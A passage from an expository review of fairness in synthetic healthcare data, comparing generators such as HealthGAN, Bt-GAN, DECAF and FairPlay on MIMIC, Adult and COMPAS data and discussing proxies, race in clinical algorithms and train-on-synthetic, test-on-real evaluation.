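Missing deaths change the overall death rate, and missing patients change the sizes of the groups. Noise changes neither, but it weakens the correlation between death and every other variable. In the last row, the correlations of death with age and with severity of illness would also halve. If the two groups' death rates converge while the overall rate and the clinical correlations stay the same, the generator has probably removed the difference between the groups.

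The analyst has to compare the number of deaths in each group with the real records, not just the totals. If the generator turned 48 of the minority's 124 deaths into survivals and changed nothing else, both groups would have a death rate of 7.6 percent and the correlation would be zero. The overall rate would fall only from 8.1 to 7.6 percent, which few readers would notice.

*Assessment of differentially private synthetic data for utility and fairness* recommends a similar precaution for the downstream model. Its evaluation reports, for each group, the share of the model's positive predictions that were right and the share of true cases it found. A model that guesses at random can have no parity gap, but its poor predictions would show up in these two figures.

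### What happened to deaths in MIMIC-III

Ramachandranpillai and colleagues do not report how many Black and White patients died in their real or synthetic data. Their mortality results come from a logistic regression trained on each dataset. The parity gap in the table is the share of White patients the model predicted would die minus the same share for Black patients. The F1 score combines the two figures from the previous paragraph and is zero for a model that never predicts a death.

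| | Real records | HealthGAN | FairGAN | Bt-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity gap, deaths in hospital | −0.046 | −0.154 | −0.004 | 0.000 |
| Parity gap, deaths in intensive care | −0.031 | −0.331 | −0.005 | 0.000 |
| AUC gap, deaths in hospital | 0.043 | 0.082 | 0.021 | 0.001 |
| F1 score, deaths in hospital | 0.396 | 0.370 | 0.328 | 0.399 |

HealthGAN more than tripled the gap in predicted hospital deaths. FairGAN nearly closed it but also had the lowest F1 score, so noise may account for part of the improvement. Bt-GAN closed the gap and predicted deaths as well as a model trained on real records, which makes noise an unlikely explanation. A shortage of deaths in the synthetic data is also an unlikely explanation, because the full version of Bt-GAN reproduced the real proportions of deaths and survivals. HealthGAN and the version of Bt-GAN without sampling steps both generated too few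 deaths.

The most likely explanation is therefore that Bt-GAN removed the difference, but the result is puzzlingly exact. The test set had about 400 Black patients, so one more predicted death among them would move the gap by 0.25 percentage points. Ramachandranpillai and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.1 points for the gap. Even if the model predicted death for exactly 5 percent of each group in the long run, chance would typically produce a gap of about one point in a sample of this size. They may have measured the gap on a larger set, such as synthetic patients.

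It is also unclear whether the gap needed closing. The negative sign most naturally means that the model trained on real records predicted death more often for Black patients. In MIMIC-IV, White patients had a higher recorded death rate than Black patients. If the same was true of this cohort, the model exaggerated Black patients' risk and Bt-GAN corrected an error. If Black patients in the cohort died more often, Bt-GAN removed a real difference. A table of recorded deaths by ethnicity would show which was the case.

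In *The Problem of Fairness in Synthetic Healthcare Data*, Bhanot, Qi and colleagues (2021) did count the records in a published dataset that HealthGAN had produced from MIMIC-III for research on race and 30-day mortality. For each subgroup, they calculated the log disparity, which compares synthetic with real odds in the same way as Bt-GAN's subgroup score. They treated values beyond ±log 0.9 as unfair and those beyond ±log 0.8 as seriously unfair, and tested whether each difference could be due to chance. In the imaginary hospital with half its deaths missing, deaths would have a log disparity of −0.74, far below the log 0.8 threshold of −0.22.

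Deaths and Black patients were highly under-represented in the HealthGAN data, while White and Asian patients were over-represented. When attributes were combined, the excess of White patients came mainly from men over 80, and the analysis also flagged Black women aged 66 to 80 who had died. Bhanot and colleagues explain that an ordinary generator has no information about which attributes are protected, so nothing requires it to reproduce small groups. They add that the noise generators introduce for privacy may also distort the proportions.

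Bhanot, Baldini and colleagues (2022), in *Downstream Fairness Caveats with Synthetic Healthcare Data*, then studied the effect on predictions. They split the real MIMIC-III data ten times, each time training HealthGAN on the training part and generating 100,000 records. The share of Black patients fell from 9.89 percent in the real data to 6.53 percent in the synthetic data, a log disparity of −0.45, while the share of White patients rose from 71.2 to 75.5 percent. Random forests trained on the real data identified a larger share of the deaths among White patients than among Black patients. Training on synthetic data narrowed this difference but reversed it in some of the ten runs.

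HealthGAN was not designed to reduce bias, so the narrower difference was an accident. On a second dataset, about heart disease, a model had treated men and women almost equally, but HealthGAN's synthetic data made it less fair and less accurate. Standard methods for making classifiers fairer also worked less well on the synthetic data than on the real data. Tests of a fairness mechanism therefore need a control without it.

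*Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) uses "disparate impact" to mean that synthetic data is less faithful to some groups than to others. According to the paper, this happens because estimates from few records are less precise, the noise that protects privacy is large relative to a small group's counts, and a simple model may be unable to represent a group whose columns have more complicated relationships. In artificial data, having few records and having complicated relationships each made the synthetic data less faithful to a group, and a group with both disadvantages fared worst.

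They also tested the kind of generator PreFair builds on, using census data on nearly 490,000 people, with about ten times as many White as Black people. For every pair of columns, they measured the difference between the synthetic and real data on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100. With AIM, the best generator, the average difference was 2.0 for White men and 8.2 for Black men at a moderate level of privacy. Without the privacy noise, the differences rose to 3.2 and 12.0. When a separate model was fitted to each group, the differences were 1.4 and 4.4 at the moderate level. But with the simplest generator, separate models roughly doubled the loss of predictive accuracy for Black men.

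Mortality is especially vulnerable to this kind of error. In the imaginary hospital, ethnicity and death share only about 0.002 bits of mutual information, so a generator that links only the most strongly related pairs of columns would almost certainly leave this pair out. It could then reproduce a difference in mortality between the groups only through other columns, such as age or insurance, and the difference could shrink or grow even without a fairness term.

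### Whether mortality should be equal

The case for removing a group difference is strongest when the recorded outcome measures the wrong thing. Obermeyer and colleagues documented the best-known example in 2019. American health-care organisations used software to choose patients with complex needs for extra care, and the software predicted future need from past health spending. White patients generally had better access to care and spent more, so equally ill Black patients appeared healthier. *Introducing the Team Card* reports that such tools affected more than 200 million people a year. According to *Improving medical machine learning models with generative balancing for equity and excellence* (Theodorou, Danek and colleagues, 2025), a label that also included health outcomes reduced the bias against Black patients by 84 percent.

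Suppose 10 percent of each group needs extra care, but spending identifies 10 percent of White patients and only 6 percent of Black patients. A generator that equalised the two rates would bring the data closer to the truth, but its choice of which additional Black patients to count would be guesswork. A better label would identify the patients who had been missed.

Hospitals seldom fail to record a death on the ward, though they can miss an illness or fail to treat it. Most of the deaths they miss happen after discharge. If patients from one group more often go home or to a hospice to die, in-hospital mortality will make that group look healthier than it is. Counting deaths within 30 days reduces this problem.

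Accurate death records still reflect unequal treatment. If doctors diagnose one group later, or its members reach hospital sicker because of poor primary care, more of them die. Treating this difference as bias and removing it from the training data would change a model's predictions, but the next patients who arrive late and sick would still face the same risk until their care improves.

In the imaginary hospital, a generator that equalised mortality would give everyone a risk of 8.1 percent. A model trained on its data would understate the minority's risk by a third and slightly overstate everyone else's. If the hospital allocated monitoring time in proportion to predicted deaths, the minority would get 10 percent of the time but account for 15 percent of the deaths. Among patients with the same predicted risk, those from the minority would die 1.6 times as often. The harm falls on whichever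 group has the higher mortality, which in the raw figures for Boston was White patients.

How the prediction is used also matters. During the COVID-19 pandemic, according to *Introducing the Team Card*, hospitals used clinical prediction models to inform decisions about who should receive intensive care. If a hospital gives scarce beds to the patients most likely to survive, overstating a patient's risk of death makes them less likely to get a bed, and understating it makes them more likely to. A dataset with equal mortality could therefore harm a group in one hospital and help it in another. The body that releases the data usually cannot know how it will be used, which is a reason not to build equal mortality into it.

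Bhanot and colleagues compared error rates in their 2022 study and avoided demographic parity for a related reason. Some conditions occur in only one group, such as Turner syndrome, which occurs only in females, so requiring equal rates would make no sense. Ramachandranpillai and colleagues warn against enforcing equality across age groups, because age affects health and the result could be unnecessary treatment. The same warning applies to ethnicity wherever one group arrives sicker than another.

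### The argument over race in clinical algorithms

Doctors have had a similar argument about formulas that use a patient's race. The main example is the estimated glomerular filtration rate, a measure of kidney function calculated from blood creatinine. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, the formula raised the result by about 16 percent for Black patients, on the theory that they had more muscle and therefore more creatinine. A Black patient with an uncorrected value of 18 would get a result of about 21. American patients can usually start to accumulate waiting time for a transplant at 20 or below, so the correction could keep that patient off the list. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* cites evidence that the formulas overestimated Black patients' kidney function and contributed to delays in getting on the list.

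Critics conclude that race does not belong in such formulas because it is a social category without a consistent biological basis, and because a correction factor applies a group average, often poorly supported, to every individual. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* adds that race may stand in for unmeasured racism, poverty and living conditions, so the predictions reflect those inequities rather than anything intrinsic to the patient.

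Defenders of including race argue that if it carries information about unmeasured risks, a model without it will underestimate some patients' risk and fail to flag them for timely care. They can also argue that the doctor's task is to predict the individual patient's risk, whatever its cause. But in the Boston emergency data, adding race reduced the share of admitted Black and Hispanic patients whom the model identified.

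Some designers have replaced race with social measures. *Exploring the Complexity of Considering Race in the Practice of Medicine* describes how the PREVENT calculator for heart disease leaves out race and uses the patient's zip code to estimate deprivation. Zip code is one of the best-known proxies for race. The designers can defend the choice, since deprivation may itself cause heart disease and the measure applies to patients of every race. In a segregated city, though, zip code still reveals much about a patient's race.

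Patients may not prefer a substitute for race to race itself. *Public Opinion on Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms* (Diao, Movva and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,750 American adults, weighted to represent the population. About 80 percent wanted their doctor to use all available information, including race, and 20 percent wanted race excluded. Close to 30 percent of Black and Hispanic respondents wanted it excluded, compared with 17 percent of White and Asian respondents. Asked about an imaginary algorithm for predicting cancer risk, 9 percent of respondents were uncomfortable with its using race, 22 percent with zip code and 39 percent with income.

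Only 8 percent of respondents were uncomfortable if the doctor explained how and why race was being used, but 31 percent were if the doctor used it without asking. Few had been told that their race had played a part in a medical decision. Diao and colleagues caution that preferences do not settle the question, and that answers about hypothetical algorithms may not match what people want when they are ill.

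Neither side's argument supports equal mortality in synthetic data. Defenders of race in clinical formulas want predictions to match real risks. Critics object to treating two people with the same measurements differently because of their race, and a generator that enforces equal mortality can do this. In the earlier hospital example, redrawing outcomes by quantile lowered the risk of Black patients on Medicaid but not of White patients on Medicaid. This is a race correction that, like the one in the kidney formula, makes Black patients look healthier than they are.

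### Adding minority patients instead

Other generators keep the real relationships and add records for groups that have too few, to help a model learn about those groups.

*Generative AI mitigates representation bias and improves model fairness* (Marchesi, Micheletti and colleagues, 2025) introduces CA-GAN, a model that generates hospital time series. It trains on all the patients, with ethnicity as a label, and then generates only Black patients. This lets it learn patterns from White patients, such as how blood pressure changes over time, and apply them to a group with few records. The study used MIMIC-III data on 4,192 patients with sepsis and 3,343 with very low blood pressure, only 395 of whom were Black. The synthetic patients largely preserved the correlations between variables.

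To test the effect on fairness, they trained a random forest to predict whether a sepsis patient's last reading of lactate, a substance in the blood that helps doctors judge how severe sepsis is, would exceed a clinical threshold. They tested the model on real patients whom the generator had not seen. With only real training data, the AUC was 0.569 for Black patients and 0.652 for White patients. After they added enough synthetic Black patients to match the number of White patients, the AUCs were 0.620 and 0.643. The gap shrank mostly because predictions for Black patients improved.

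The improvement was uneven. In a separate test, a neural network forecast the readings of Black patients with low blood pressure. Adding synthetic data reduced its median error across 13 variables from 8.5 to 6.8, but the error doubled for creatinine and nearly tripled for the coma score. Marchesi and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data cannot fully address historical bias and discrimination in the records.

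Salarian and colleagues add minority records earlier, before the generator is trained. They found that three generators trained on MIMIC-III, including HealthGAN, gave many subgroups the wrong share of the synthetic data. Adding a small number of records for the under-represented subgroups made the shares much more accurate. This corrects the problem of missing patients that Bhanot and colleagues found, but the generator is still left to copy the relationship between insurance and death.

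FairPlay, the system of Theodorou and colleagues, goes further by balancing deaths as well as groups. It trains a language model on hospital records to generate new ones for a given ethnicity and outcome, then adds generated records until every combination of ethnicity and outcome is as common as the most common one. Averaged over five kinds of downstream model, the F1 score for predicting death rose from 0.376 to 0.457 on data from many American hospitals and from 0.296 to 0.329 on MIMIC-IV.

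The AUC did not improve, so the models were no better at ranking patients by risk. Much of the gain in F1 score probably comes from the cut-off. A model trained on data in which half the patients die predicts death more readily, which raises the score when real deaths are rare. Lowering the original model's cut-off might have had a similar effect, though Theodorou and colleagues count not having to adjust a cut-off among FairPlay's advantages. Fairness between racial groups improved only slightly, with the ratio of the minority groups' F1 score to that of White patients moving from 1.22 to 1.20, where 1 means equal.

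FairPlay makes death equally common in every ethnic group, so its augmented dataset satisfies demographic parity exactly, but this does little about proxies. The table shows both approaches applied to the earlier hospital with 200 Black and 800 White patients, assuming that the generators work perfectly. The last column is again for a downstream model that uses only insurance.

| Training data | Medicaid, Black / White | Deaths, Black / White | Gap among real patients |
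|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 50% / 10% | 15% / 11% | 4 points |
| Black patients added to match White patients | 50% / 10% | 15% / 11% | 4 points |
| Every combination of ethnicity and outcome equally common | 57% / 14% | 50% / 50% | 6 points |

Adding Black patients does not change the gap, and neither did equal group sizes. Balancing the deaths as well makes the gap larger, because the model now predicts risks of around 50 percent for everybody, and the difference between patients with and without Medicaid grows as the predicted risks rise. Rescaling the predictions to the real death rate would reduce the gap to about 3 points. FairPlay draws each synthetic record from the real pattern for its ethnicity and outcome, so Black patients who died are still more likely to have Medicaid than Black patients who survived. A model can therefore still learn from insurance what it can no longer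 learn from ethnicity.

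## Testing models trained on the synthetic data

FairPlay makes deaths equally common in every ethnic group. This makes a table fair by the usual measure, but it does not make the models trained on it fair. To check whether they are, an analyst has to train some models on the synthetic table and test them on data from real patients.

### How a fair table produces an unfair model

A hypothetical city has two ethnic groups of equal size, A and B. In group A, 80 percent of people live in a deprived area, compared with 20 percent in group B. Whatever their ethnicity, 14 percent of hospital patients from the deprived area die, compared with 6 percent of those from elsewhere. Group A's mortality is therefore 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 6 = 12.4 percent, and group B's is 7.6 percent.

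A generator closes this 4.8-point gap by lowering every risk in group A by 2.4 points and raising every risk in group B by 2.4 points, which brings both groups to 10 percent. It leaves everyone's area unchanged.

| | Deprived area | Elsewhere | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, real records | 14% | 6% | 12.4% |
| Group B, real records | 14% | 6% | 7.6% |
| Group A, synthetic records | 11.6% | 3.6% | 10% |
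| Group B, synthetic records | 16.4% | 8.4% | 10% |

The synthetic table satisfies demographic parity exactly. A hospital uses it to train a model whose only input is the patient's area. Of the synthetic patients from the deprived area, 80 percent belong to group A, so the model predicts a risk of 0.8 × 11.6 + 0.2 × 16.4 = 12.56 percent there. For the rest of the city it predicts 7.44 percent. When the hospital applies the model to real patients, the average prediction is 11.5 percent for group A and 8.5 percent for group B. The gap between these averages is about 64 percent of the original gap.

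The share of the gap that survives is 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the proxy and ethnicity, here 0.6. The generator's correction depends on ethnicity, so a model without that column can apply it only as far as the proxy reveals group membership. For a model with many columns, r² is the share of the variation in ethnicity that they explain together. The redacted nursing notes from MIMIC-III explained about a third of that variation, so a model that used only such notes would keep about two-thirds of a gap that a generator had closed in this way.

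A model that also takes ethnicity as an input learns all four synthetic risks, and its average prediction is 10 percent for both groups. But if the hospital gives extra monitoring to everyone with a predicted risk above 10 percent, the model selects all the patients from the deprived area and nobody else. That is 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B, the same as if it had learned from the real records. With a cut-off of 8 percent, it selects 80 percent of group A and all of group B. A test should therefore report both the average predicted risk in each group and the share of each group that the model selects at the cut-offs people will use. Krchova and colleagues aim for parity at every cut-off for the same reason.

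### Fairness where the model will be used

Van Breugel and colleagues' definition of fairness accounts for this problem. Let P′ be the distribution of the synthetic data and P the distribution of the people the model will be used on. P′ is fair with respect to P if the best possible predictor trained on P′ meets the chosen fairness definition when applied to P. In the example, the synthetic table is fair with respect to itself if the predictor sees ethnicity, because the average predictions are equal. It is not fair with respect to the real city when the user has only the area column.

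*Beyond Privacy* (2023) describes how a synthetic table with a randomly assigned protected attribute can mislead even a careful user. The user checks the model on the synthetic rows, finds that its predictions are unrelated to the attribute, and deploys it with confidence.

P can describe a population other than that of the hospital that supplied the records. The area-only model predicts a risk 5.12 points higher for people from deprived areas. In a city where the same share of each group lives in deprived areas, that difference would produce no gap between the groups. In a more segregated city, where 95 percent of group A and 5 percent of group B live in deprived areas, the gap would be 0.9 × 5.12 = 4.6 points, almost as large as the gap the generator was meant to remove. A publisher who describes a table as fair should therefore name the population for which it is fair.

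The definition refers to the *best* predictor because van Breugel and colleagues assume that users will care only about performance. Such a user gets close to the best predictor only with a flexible model and plenty of data. A simpler model, or one with fewer columns, may rely on a proxy that the best predictor would ignore, so the test should include several kinds of model, with and without the ethnicity column. Van Breugel and colleagues also point out that some fairness definitions, such as equal error rates, depend on the downstream model's mistakes. A generator cannot guarantee that these definitions will be met, so an analyst can only check them after training the downstream model.

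### Train on synthetic, test on real

The standard procedure has five steps:

1. Set aside some real patients before training the generator, with all of a patient's stays on the same side of the split.
2. Train the generator on the remaining patients, once with its fairness mechanism and once without, keeping the other settings and the random seed the same.
3. Train the same kinds of downstream model on both synthetic tables and on the real training records.
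4. Apply every model to the real patients set aside, and record its AUC, average predicted risk, share selected and error rates for each ethnic group.
5. Repeat everything with new seeds, and average the differences between matched runs.

The model trained on real records is the baseline. Comparing it with the model trained on the ordinary synthetic table shows how synthesis alone affects accuracy and fairness. Comparing the models trained on the two synthetic tables shows the effect of the fairness mechanism.

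*Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (2025) applies the procedure to models that predict mortality and length of stay, and repeats it with five differently trained downstream models. It also covers the reverse procedure, testing a model trained on real records on synthetic ones, to find out whether synthetic patients could serve as a test set. A table with altered outcomes cannot. In the two-group example, a model trained on real records with the area column estimates both groups' risk correctly, but on the synthetic patients it would appear to overstate group A's risk by 2.4 points and understate group B's by the same amount.

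Andrey and colleagues give a formula for whether synthetic data serve some groups worse than others. Let u(k) be a model's performance on real people in group k. Synthetic data have no disparate impact, in their sense of the term, if for every pair of groups k and s

|[u_synthetic(k) − u_real(k)] − [u_synthetic(s) − u_real(s)]| ≤ τ,

where the subscript names the training data and τ is a tolerance chosen in advance. The lactate experiment of Marchesi and colleagues can illustrate the calculation, although they added synthetic patients to real ones instead of replacing them. The AUC rose by 0.051 for Black patients and fell by 0.009 for White patients, so the difference is 0.060. That would exceed a tolerance of 0.05, although the change helped the group that had been worse off. An analyst should therefore keep the sign. A value of zero is no proof of fairness either, since it only means that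 both groups gained or lost equally. Andrey and colleagues say explicitly that the models could still be less accurate for one group than for another.

The parity part of the test uses only the model's predictions, so an analyst can run it on recent patients whose outcomes aren't known yet. It is also more precise than a comparison of recorded deaths. If predictions have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points within each group, the gap in average predicted risk has a standard error of about half a point in a test set of 400 Black and 3,600 White patients. With the same numbers of patients, the gap in recorded deaths in the imaginary hospital had a standard error of 1.7 points.

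### DECAF on the Adult data

Van Breugel and colleagues tested DECAF in this way on the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute. They trained a small neural network on each synthetic dataset, tested it on the records of 2,000 real people, and repeated the experiment ten times. The direct effect in the table is the change in the model's predictions when only the recorded sex is switched.

| Training data | AUC | Direct effect of sex | Parity gap |
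|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.807 | 0.116 | 0.180 |
| Ordinary GAN | 0.567 | 0.023 | 0.089 |
| Ordinary GAN, sex deleted | 0.612 | 0 | 0.120 |
| Wasserstein GAN | 0.798 | 0.120 | 0.189 |
| Wasserstein GAN, sex deleted | 0.739 | 0 | 0.078 |
| FairGAN | 0.766 | 0.009 | 0.097 |
| DECAF, no cuts | 0.781 | 0.152 | 0.198 |
| DECAF, sex deleted | 0.769 | 0 | 0.044 |
| DECAF, cuts for unawareness | 0.765 | 0.004 | 0.054 |
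| DECAF, cuts for conditional fairness | 0.769 | 0.003 | 0.039 |
| DECAF, cuts for demographic parity | 0.672 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

FairGAN shows why a test needs both fairness measures. It almost eliminated the direct effect, but about half of the parity gap remained. Switching the sex column hardly changed the predictions, so nearly all of the remaining gap must have come through other columns associated with sex. If direct and indirect effects simply added up, those proxies would account for 0.064 of the gap with real training data and 0.088 with FairGAN's data. The two effects need not add up exactly, but there is no sign in these figures that FairGAN weakened the indirect one.

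The ordinary GAN had a smaller parity gap than FairGAN, though it has no fairness mechanism. Its AUC of 0.567 suggests that weak prediction was the reason.

DECAF with sex deleted had a slightly smaller gap than DECAF with the direct link cut, and about the same AUC, even though deletion should in theory push the direct effect of sex into its proxies. The main drawback of deletion was that the synthetic data was less realistic.

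Deleting ethnicity achieved much less. Van Breugel and colleagues had added unjustified refusals for one ethnic group to the credit data. Deleting ethnicity from these data reduced the parity gap from 0.520 to 0.406 for the Wasserstein GAN and from 0.506 to 0.413 for ADS-GAN, a generator designed to make individuals harder to identify. The dataset has only 379 applicants, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that the remaining columns accounted for most of the disparity.

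### Ten generators and 2,640 runs

In September 2026, Golob and colleagues tested DECAF's three sets of cuts on ten generators. Three fit an undirected graph to noisy counts, as PreFair does. Four are causal GANs, including DECAF itself, and two replace the GAN with a diffusion model for each column. The tenth uses TabPFN, a model pre-trained on many tables, which takes the real rows as context and needs no further training. Six generators offer differential privacy and ran at three privacy settings each, while the other four ran in one configuration. With two datasets, three lists of protected and admissible features, five seeds, and four versions of each generator (one without cuts and one for each set of cuts), the total is 2,640 runs.

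Each run trained a classifier on the synthetic table and tested it on the 30 percent of real people whom the generator had not seen. Where a list has several protected attributes, the parity gap is the largest gap for any of them, so the results do not separate ethnicity from the rest. On Adult, sex is on every list, race on two and native country on one. Since income differs greatly between men and women there, the Adult figures probably reflect mainly the gap between the sexes. On COMPAS, race is on every list, sex on two and age on one.

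The table gives the average gap and AUC for each family, with the private generators at the middle privacy setting. A classifier trained on real data had an AUC of 0.863 on Adult and 0.697 on COMPAS.

| Generators | Links cut | Adult gap | Adult AUC | COMPAS gap | COMPAS AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected graph | None | 0.210 | 0.794 | 0.234 | 0.662 |
| | Direct only | 0.192 | 0.795 | 0.192 | 0.666 |
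| | Conditional fairness | 0.125 | 0.737 | 0.178 | 0.644 |
| | Demographic parity | 0.103 | 0.640 | 0.168 | 0.626 |
| Causal GAN | None | 0.164 | 0.770 | 0.254 | 0.653 |
| | Direct only | 0.144 | 0.762 | 0.216 | 0.649 |
| | Conditional fairness | 0.036 | 0.612 | 0.219 | 0.620 |
| | Demographic parity | 0.018 | 0.535 | 0.160 | 0.554 |
| Causal diffusion | None | 0.159 | 0.805 | 0.218 | 0.647 |
| | Direct only | 0.159 | 0.805 | 0.156 | 0.633 |
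| | Conditional fairness | 0.039 | 0.622 | 0.159 | 0.601 |
| | Demographic parity | 0.025 | 0.493 | 0.137 | 0.515 |
| TabPFN | None | 0.200 | 0.846 | 0.338 | 0.693 |
| | Direct only | 0.200 | 0.842 | 0.226 | 0.676 |
| | Conditional fairness | 0.081 | 0.655 | 0.225 | 0.633 |
| | Demographic parity | 0.056 | 0.489 | 0.104 | 0.536 |

On Adult, cutting only the direct link left the gap unchanged for causal diffusion and TabPFN. The whole gap came through the other columns, so a generator that satisfied fairness through unawareness did not reduce the gap in its users' predictions. Cutting the routes through proxies reduced the gap to 0.039 for causal diffusion and 0.081 for TabPFN under conditional fairness, and to 0.025 and 0.056 under demographic parity. None of the lists of admissible columns for Adult includes marital status or family role, so these are probably among the main proxies.

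The results were different for COMPAS. Cutting the direct link reduced the gap from 0.218 to 0.156 for causal diffusion and from 0.338 to 0.226 for TabPFN, but the further cuts for conditional fairness hardly reduced it further. This is because the COMPAS graph needs hardly any more cuts for conditional fairness than for unawareness, and prior offences are on two of the three lists of accepted variables. A publisher who uses either of those lists is therefore choosing to keep any racial difference that passes through arrest records.

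The parity cuts sharply reduced AUC. On Adult, it fell to 0.493 for causal diffusion and 0.489 for TabPFN, slightly worse than guessing. The classifiers treated the groups almost equally because they had learned nothing about income. Cutting undirected graphs preserved more accuracy but also more of the gap between groups. Golob and colleagues calculated that each cut in a causal graph reduced AUC about two and a half times as much as a cut in an undirected one. They attribute this to timing, since an undirected generator excludes the pair of columns before it fits the data, whereas a causal one has to produce values from combinations absent from its training data.

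The cuts barely changed how closely the synthetic tables resembled the real ones. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the average distance between the real and synthetic data, measured over pairs of columns, changed by 0.001 under conditional fairness and 0.003 under demographic parity. The differences between generators were far larger, from 0.04 to 0.83. A buyer who compared only the distributions could not tell whether a generator had made any cuts or whether they had worked.

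A broken generator can also pass a fairness test. In 168 of 360 runs, adding a common privacy mechanism to the kind of GAN that DECAF uses produced a table in which every row had the same outcome. A classifier trained on such a table makes the same prediction for everyone, so it shows no gap between groups. Golob and colleagues therefore excluded from the comparison any run whose matched table without cuts gave an AUC of 0.6 or less. This rule removes generators that were useless even without cuts, but keeps those that the cuts made useless.

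### How much of the improvement is lost accuracy

To estimate how much of each improvement came from lost accuracy alone, Golob and colleagues used a noise control. They scrambled the outcomes until a classifier lost as much AUC as it had lost through the cuts. The table gives the results for two of the generators over 11 datasets.

| Generator | Share of the gap reduction that noise alone achieved, conditional fairness | The same, demographic parity |
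|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 82% | 98% |
| Causal diffusion | 75% | 96% |

Under demographic parity, the cuts did little better than noise. Under conditional fairness, between a fifth and a quarter of the reduction came from choosing the right links. The 11 datasets cover several kinds of disparity, so the figures are not specific to ethnicity.

How much better a generator's cuts do than noise depends on what else the table contains. Suppose a hospital table has a blood test that predicts death well and is unrelated to ethnicity. If the generator cuts only the link from area to death, the gap disappears and the model's AUC falls only slightly, because the model can still use the blood test. Noise that lowered the AUC by the same amount would leave most of the gap. In the Adult data, almost every useful predictor of income is also related to sex, so a generator cannot remove the gap without removing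 most of the information about income. In intensive care, some clinical measurements may have little to do with ethnicity, so cuts might outperform noise by a wider margin.

The noise control may also exaggerate how much noise alone narrows the gap. Suppose a man in the Adult data has a 60 percent chance of a high income, and scrambling redraws half of all outcomes at the overall rate of 24 percent. His chance in the scrambled data is then 42 percent, so a model with a cut-off of 50 percent no longer selects him. It selects only people whose real chance is above 76 percent. But scrambling doesn't change the order of people's risks, so with plenty of data the AUC barely falls. Noise strong enough to lower the AUC noticeably may leave the model selecting hardly anyone from either group, and the gap then vanishes.

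The cuts also push predictions towards the overall average, so part of their effect at a fixed cut-off may likewise be an artefact of that shift. An analyst can avoid both problems by setting the cut-off for each training set so that the same share of people is selected every time. In the two-group example, when the half of patients with the highest predicted risk are selected, the area-only model has a gap of 60 points whether it was trained on the real records, the corrected table or a scrambled one.

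### Correcting the model instead of the table

The user of a synthetic table can also make the downstream model fairer. *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) compares eight established methods for doing this on data from differentially private generators, mainly AIM, which did best in tests by Andrey and colleagues. Three of the methods alter the table before training, two constrain the training, and three adjust the finished model's predictions. The datasets were Adult and a similar census dataset from Utah, both with gender as the protected attribute; COMPAS, with race; and an artificial dataset with known bias. Each experiment ran with 20 seeds, 12 privacy settings and three kinds of classifier, and all final measurements used real people's records held out from training.

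Across almost 21,000 matched pairs, applying a fairness method reduced the parity gap in 74 percent of them, by 0.088 on average. In 73 percent of pairs, it reduced the difference between the groups in the share of true cases found, by 0.119 on average. But the difference in accuracy between the groups grew slightly, by 0.020, and shrank in only 40 percent of pairs.

Adjusting the predictions after training worked best. One successful method, reject option classification, changes predictions close to the cut-off in favour of the disadvantaged group. Another, equalised-odds post-processing, changes some predictions at random, with different probabilities for each group, until the error rates match. Angelozzi and Arcolezi scored every result on a combination of fairness and predictive performance. The better of these two methods beat the best method applied before training in 73 percent of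 comparisons and the best applied during training in 79 percent. They suggest that correcting the predictions is less vulnerable to noise in the synthetic data because the correction does not have to be learned from that data.

Both methods need to know a person's group when they make the prediction, and they can give different answers to two patients with identical records because of their ethnicity. They also need data for tuning, and the main experiments used real records that the privacy guarantee did not cover. Many people use synthetic data because they have no access to the real records. When Angelozzi and Arcolezi repeated the tuning with privacy-protected records, the same two methods still did best. But tuning on a fairness-oriented table could fail. If the table's generator has made area unrelated to ethnicity, the model's predictions will look equal across the synthetic groups,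 and the method will find nothing to correct.

Golob and colleagues tested their cuts in the same benchmark, using MST, the generator PreFair builds on. The next table gives the parity gap on real people, by gender for Adult and by race for COMPAS, at the weaker of two privacy settings.

| Where the correction happens | Method | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | None | 0.073 | 0.190 |
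| Before training | Reweighing | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| Before training | Disparate impact remover | 0.105 | 0.205 |
| Before training | Learned fair representations | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| During training | Exponentiated gradient | 0.058 | 0.053 |
| During training | Grid search | 0.073 | 0.190 |
| After training | Reject option | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| After training | Equalised odds | 0.015 | 0.023 |
| After training | Calibrated equalised odds | 0.040 | 0.415 |
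| In the generator | Cut direct link | 0.062 | 0.155 |
| In the generator | Cuts for conditional fairness | 0.029 | 0.155 |
| In the generator | Cuts for demographic parity | 0.006 | 0.148 |

The generator's parity cuts did best for gender on Adult. For race on COMPAS, they left most of the gap, and equalised-odds post-processing did far better. With stronger privacy, the cuts for conditional fairness did not reduce the gap on COMPAS, which was 0.111 compared with 0.109 for an uncorrected model. None of the models predicted well, though. Nearly all were within a percentage point of the accuracy of always predicting the most common outcome, which is 76 percent on Adult and 53 percent on COMPAS, and the learned fair representations fell below it. The ranking might change with a more informative synthetic table.

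Golob and colleagues conclude that a publisher should still prefer the cuts, because a user can drop or replace a downstream correction, while the effect of a cut in the generator stays in the table. Andrey and colleagues argue that the generator should copy the real data as faithfully as possible and that a suitable learning algorithm should handle fairness. The faithful table seems the better choice for a hospital that trains its own model and knows how it will be used, since the hospital can correct the predictions for its own patients and keep the clinical information. The argument for cuts is strongest when the publisher knows which outcome users will predict and has reason to think they will not check for bias.

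In *Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?*, Liu, Deho and colleagues (2025) applied four corrections to synthetic tables before training and report that these improved fairness more than the same corrections did on real data. One of their three datasets concerns race, and the other two concern sex and disability. The race dataset covers 21,792 American law students, with success in the first-year exam as the outcome. Their fairness score, on which 1 is perfect, combines differences between groups in ranking, error rates and the share of true positives found.

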